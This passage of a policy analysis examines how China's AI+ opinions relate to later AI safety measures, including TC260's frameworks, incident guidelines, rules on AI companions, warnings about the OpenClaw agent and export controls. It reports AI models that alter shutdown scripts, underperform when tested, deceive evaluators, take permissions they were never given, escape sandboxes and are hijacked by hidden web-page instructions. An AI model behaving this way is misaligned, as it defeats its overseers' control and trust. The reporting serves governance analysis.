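Chinese officials reject the idea of a trade-off. An NDRC official said in an interview on the day the opinions came out that the plan would give the market direction, confidence, tangible benefits and acceleration (GMT8 Press, *National Development and Reform Commission*, 2025, in rough English). The official included governance of security risks and "job challenges" under direction, as something that sets clear expectations. The NDRC uses the same reasoning when it presents better laws as a source of confidence for companies and their customers.

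The NDRC's idea of order is also partly economic. Zhu, in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap for Rolling Out National AI+ Action*, reports that three days later the commission promised measures to carry out the plan while preventing "disorderly competition". Singer describes the underlying problem: local governments that don't coordinate can waste money in cycles of hyper-competition, known in China as "involution".

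Science and Technology Daily's September 2025 commentary, *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development*, covers the faults named in item 14 and adds adversarial attacks, deepfakes, privacy leaks and AI-driven cyberattacks. It calls these risks "stage-specific challenges" and predicts that advances in explainability, alignment and risk assessment will resolve them. It uses the word "uncontrollability" for models that are opaque, easy to attack or prone to hallucination, not for systems that resist human control.

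This argument is most persuasive for ordinary faults. If an AI maintenance system misses fewer broken machines, it becomes both safer and more useful, and the factory has good reason to pay for the improvement. Frontier risks are different because some grow with capability. A model that gets better at biology becomes more useful to poisoners as well as doctors, and the developer may earn nothing from preventing the misuse. The newspaper doesn't address this, and its confidence that technical progress will deal with the risks seems misplaced in these cases.

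The commentary also blurs the difference between making AI safe and using AI to keep order. To show how the opinions balance development and security, it describes a "four-in-one" governance system made up of better law, a public safety system that includes robots and digital humans, cyberspace governance, and AI-assisted emergency response. The last three resemble the opinions' passage on using AI to protect the public. Using AI this way does not make the AI itself safe, since a system that helps the police or rescue services can still hallucinate.

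On ethics, the Science and Technology Daily article recommends using reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards preferred outputs, to embed traditional Chinese culture and core socialist values in models. It presents this as a form of alignment, the usual term for making AI systems act as people intend. Every developer has to choose some values for a model, but this article, published in an official newspaper, calls for the state's values and describes the result as "ethical security", which makes it a clear example in support of critics such as Wang.

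### Where the readings divide

Analysts disagree about whether the clauses will produce rules. Concordia AI's account implies that they will, piecemeal, through standards and amendments to existing laws. If deployment takes priority, item 14 may do little more than supply wording for later plans. Sheehan suggests that the opinions could also change behaviour without any new rule. They give officials some political cover for experiments that might fail, and their call for copyright rules that suit AI development could encourage judges to let companies train on protected works. Both effects would favour developers. Sheehan thinks plans like this have most of their influence in the first two years or so. On that timetable, any new duty for developers that grows out of items 13 and 14 should be visible by late 2027.

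Analysts also differ on whether the clauses cover frontier risks. The wording allows that reading, so coverage depends on what officials and standards bodies choose to monitor. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, now chairs a TC260 group on AI safety and called at its first meeting in March 2026 for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to AI Safety in China. Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release would be much stronger evidence than his speech that the clauses cover these risks in practice.

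The provisions could protect the security of patients, workers, company networks or the Party, and Chinese institutions don't clearly separate these. One of Zhou Bowen's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The contents of the assessments will be more informative than the membership, particularly whether regulators ask developers for keyword lists, tests of dangerous capabilities, or a way for injured people to complain.

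The hardest disagreement is over whether adoption or caution takes priority when the two conflict. Zhou Hui's account of the drafting suggests that adoption does. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that when several American AI leaders called for slower frontier development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". In the same month, Xi said on a visit to Washington that AI "must be kept under human control", so Beijing apparently wants to control AI without slowing its development.

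Yet Chinese authorities have put caution first in the past. The CAC held back language models in 2023 because it feared losing control of online speech. In 2025, Singer recounts, technology companies had to switch off AI functions nationwide during the four-day university entrance exam to prevent cheating. In both cases the government was protecting something it already considered essential to political or social order, and neither involved a frontier risk.

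## What has happened since, and which readings it supports

In the fifteen months after the AI+ opinions came out, Chinese agencies issued emergency guidelines, two regulations, two new versions of TC260's framework and draft export controls. Most of these match something in items 13 and 14, but it is much harder to find one that was issued because of those items.

### New rules and where they came from

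Emergency response is the best test, because item 14 calls for it and TC260 published practice guidelines on it within four weeks, on 22 September 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the guidelines cover content incidents, which involve harmful or illegal information; data incidents, such as leaks, tampering and poisoning; and cyberattacks, such as altering a model or knocking a service offline. Incidents are graded on four levels by the importance of the services or data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. Providers should monitor a model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic, with automatic alerts. In an emergency they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model, as well as report to regulators.

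The guidelines fill two of the gaps in item 14, on what to monitor and how to judge how serious an incident is. But TC260 was probably working on them before the opinions came out. Four weeks is very little time to write a technical document from scratch, and the guidelines closely follow China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents. AI Safety in China also links them to Xi's speech of April 2025, not to the opinions.

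The legislature's amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, passed on 28 October 2025, also matches the opinions' wording. Under its new Article 20, the state will improve AI ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. The article is in a chapter on what the state supports and promotes, which helps explain why it gives developers no new duties. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* nevertheless treats it as a statutory basis for later AI rules. That could matter because the opinions themselves carry no penalties.

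In March 2026, the 15th Five-Year Plan repeated the call for monitoring, warning and emergency response and extended risk management to the whole life cycle of an AI system. The wording could come directly from Xi's speech or through item 14. According to AI Safety in China, the only concrete risks the plan names are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches". None of these is in item 14, which suggests that drafters treat such lists as examples. The newsletter also says the plan calls for *strengthening* security assessments and algorithm registration, where the opinions say only "optimize". This is weak evidence for more thorough checks, because it rests on one verb in a summary.

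Planners have followed up most visibly on the sentence about jobs. Several sections of the Five-Year Plan cover employment, with promises to monitor AI's effect on the labour market, support retraining and help people keep their jobs. Earlier in 2026, the government had announced that it was preparing a separate policy document on AI and employment. Sheehan was right to take the sentence seriously, although none of these promises would slow the adoption of AI.

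Graded management has also become more specific. Framework 2.0, which TC260 published in September 2025, sets out five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. So a medical chatbot's grade should reflect both the model's abilities and the hospital setting. TC260 was also recruiting experts for a national standard on grading AI applications, and in April 2026 it included the subject among its six priorities for the year.

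Regulators issued binding rules that same month. On 2 April the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued the final version of a regulation on ethics reviews. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects before they start, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text dropped that qualifier, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The regulation goes further than item 13, which left open whether ethics codes should be binding. On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions. AI Safety in China doesn't link either regulation to the opinions.

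Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described the CAC as in no rush to issue binding law and as keeping its influence through TC260's yearly frameworks. The two regulations modify that judgement, because by the following spring the CAC was issuing binding law as well as using the frameworks.

A general AI law is still some way off. Legal 500 reports that the legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. In March 2026 its standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research", as it had a year earlier. In April a group at Nanjing University released a 13-page proposal for a "basic law", the third proposal from experts and less than half as long as either of the others. State media published two articles that month opposing a unified law, one of them on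 the grounds that conditions were "not ripe". The new body of AI law that Zhong Lun predicted has emerged only piecemeal.

Concordia AI's expectation that rules would come gradually and piecemeal has held up better than the view that item 14 would produce only rhetoric. But the rules came from bodies already working on the subject, and the opinions look more like a record of existing government commitments than the cause of the rules. The opinions' influence on adoption is far clearer, since Chongqing's plan cites them and aims to exceed their adoption target, but they set no numerical target for safety.

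### Frontier risks

Framework 2.0 came out weeks after the opinions and covered dangers that item 14 leaves out, including knowledge useful for making weapons, the abuse of open-source models and the loss of human control. It also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. Wang said the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

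The drafters of the opinions almost certainly knew about these dangers, so a division of labour more likely explains the difference. The NDRC wrote a plan for spreading AI, while the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the CAC guided the framework, which could preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

A year later, the CAC itself warned explicitly about loss of control. At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy director in its cybersecurity bureau, listed five groups of AI risk, reported in Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The first group, which is close to item 14, covered opaque reasoning, errors caused by small disturbances, and discrimination learned from data. Wang said these faults seriously limit the use of AI where safety requirements are high, which is also why the NDRC cares about them. The second was "extreme loss of control".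 Wang referred to recent safety tests in which agents had escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attacked real systems. Wang also warned that AI makes it easier to enter ethically sensitive fields such as biology and genetics.

Framework 3.0 followed on 14 September. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI is beginning to speed up its own development through "recursive self-improvement", and that people might be unable to predict or control the pace and direction of this process. The framework lists ways a model may depart from what people intend, such as acquiring permissions it was never given, deceiving evaluators, hiding its abilities or refusing instructions. One passage describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, and others that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. Another category covers agents that start a cyberattack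 on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. The framework calls for work on shared rules for "catastrophic risks" and has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

One sentence in TC260's Framework 3.0 bears directly on item 14. Under the principle on preventing loss of control, it calls for Xi's three systems as a way to keep AI under human control. Chinese standards writers evidently consider these systems suitable for frontier risks, which supports Concordia AI's defence of general mechanisms.

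The opinions still get little credit for this. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presents the earlier frameworks as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal. The preface to version 3.0 doesn't mention AI+.

Framework 3.0 is also voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. Whether they do will depend partly on testing, which has progressed unevenly. In 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published AI safety results covering only hallucinations and the security of coding models. In February 2026 it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI safety benchmark. According to AI Safety in China, however,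 the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of these risks. These steps fall far short of requiring developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

Thirteen Chinese firms signed commitments on agent safety through an industry alliance in early February 2026, which fits item 14's call for "industry self-discipline". Like the framework, these commitments give the regulator little to enforce.

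### Whose security the measures protect

The examples in the emergency guidelines are fairly direct evidence that national security is the top priority. The example of an incident at the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, while a mass leak of sensitive personal data is at the second level. These are only examples, and the grading criteria include social harm, so an accident that injured many people could presumably also reach the highest level.

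The content category supports the same reading. It takes its definition of harmful and illegal information from existing national standards, which include political content. The headline of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) is a little too narrow, since the consultancy itself notes that the guidelines also deal with other risks, such as cyberattacks. AI that shares hacking techniques also counts as a content incident, and preventing that would protect a hospital's computers as much as the Party. For a patient, the bigger problem is that a mistaken diagnosis doesn't clearly fit any of the three incident types, even though item 14 lists hallucination as a risk.

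Other measures protect people more directly. The rules on AI companions require a provider to intervene when a user is at risk of suicide and to notify a guardian or emergency contact. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* says the rules focus particularly on psychological risks. These duties would be hard to explain as censorship.

Officials also discuss China's position against the United States in terms of security. Wang Lihong's fifth group of risks, "technological hegemony", covered export controls, the spread of foreign values through training data, and false test reports that smear other countries' models. Framework 3.0 likewise treats foreign restrictions on chips and software as a supply-chain risk. Science and Technology Daily's reading of "security and controllability" as self-reliance therefore reflects a real strand of official thinking. But the complaint about test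 reports could undermine safety, because if officials regard unfavourable foreign evaluations as attacks, they may be slower to act on real faults that those evaluations reveal.

Reading security as state control explains how incidents are ranked better than it explains the full set of measures. The same agencies are trying to protect the Party, children, company networks and China's access to chips, and they use the word anquan for all of these.

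### When adoption and caution conflict

AI companions are the clearest case, because the opinions encourage them and regulators later had to decide what to forbid. The CAC's draft of December 2025 covered all "human-like" AI. The final version, in force since 15 July 2026, covers only services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", and it exempts educational tutors and productivity assistants. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in a crisis, such as when a user had suicidal thoughts. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures", which would be much cheaper for a company with millions of users. The agencies even added childcare to the uses they want to encourage.

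For children, however, the agencies made the rules stricter. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual family members or any other virtual intimate relationship. Users under 14 need a parent's consent. Providers must also have separate modes for different age groups, whereas the draft had required only one mode for all minors. The regulation also forbids content for minors that may lead them to copy unsafe behaviour or that produces extreme emotions.

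AI Safety in China reads the result as encouragement within defined limits, which seems right. The CAC mostly relaxed safeguards that would have burdened the whole industry, but it accepted a loss of business where the users were children. A product that helps parents with childcare is welcome, but the company must ensure that the product doesn't present itself to the child as a grandmother. Within a year, other agencies had supplied the protection for children that the opinions lack.

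With agents, the government has promoted adoption while warning about security risks. The opinions set a target of more than 70% penetration for smart devices and agents by 2027, and in March 2026 the premier's annual work report called for faster adoption of agents. On 5 February, the industry ministry had already issued a warning through its vulnerability database about OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on a user's computer and use its files. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a play on the agent's name.

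AI Safety in China describes official warnings, advice, security tests and draft guidance on installing and removing OpenClaw, but no general ban. The guidance suggests that officials expect people to keep using it. TC260 then published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards, six of them as priorities for the next one to two years. Some of the standards may therefore arrive after the 2027 adoption date. In this case, adoption came first and the safeguards are still being developed, which is broadly consistent with the deployment-first reading.

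The opinions support open source, but on 16 October 2026 China proposed a stricter limit on it through export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving large models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. The proposal would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities.

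Most open-source work would continue much as before. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry expects to grant almost as soon as a company applies. Overseas customers could also keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs (connections that let software use a model remotely). The ministry's spokesperson said installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. In AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's headline on the controls was "not the end of open weight" (open-weight models are ones that anyone can download).

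Even so, the state has gained a checkpoint. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement, before any final rule. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a state-media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them abroad. The registration requirement is light now, but the government could tighten it if a future model worried it.

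The ministry described the exemptions as an example of graded management, a phrase the opinions also use. The proposal is also striking because it has legal force behind it and deals so directly with a frontier risk, while the domestic framework is voluntary. But export controls govern only what leaves the country, so they would stop a Chinese laboratory from selling an autonomous hacking system to a foreign buyer but not from building one.
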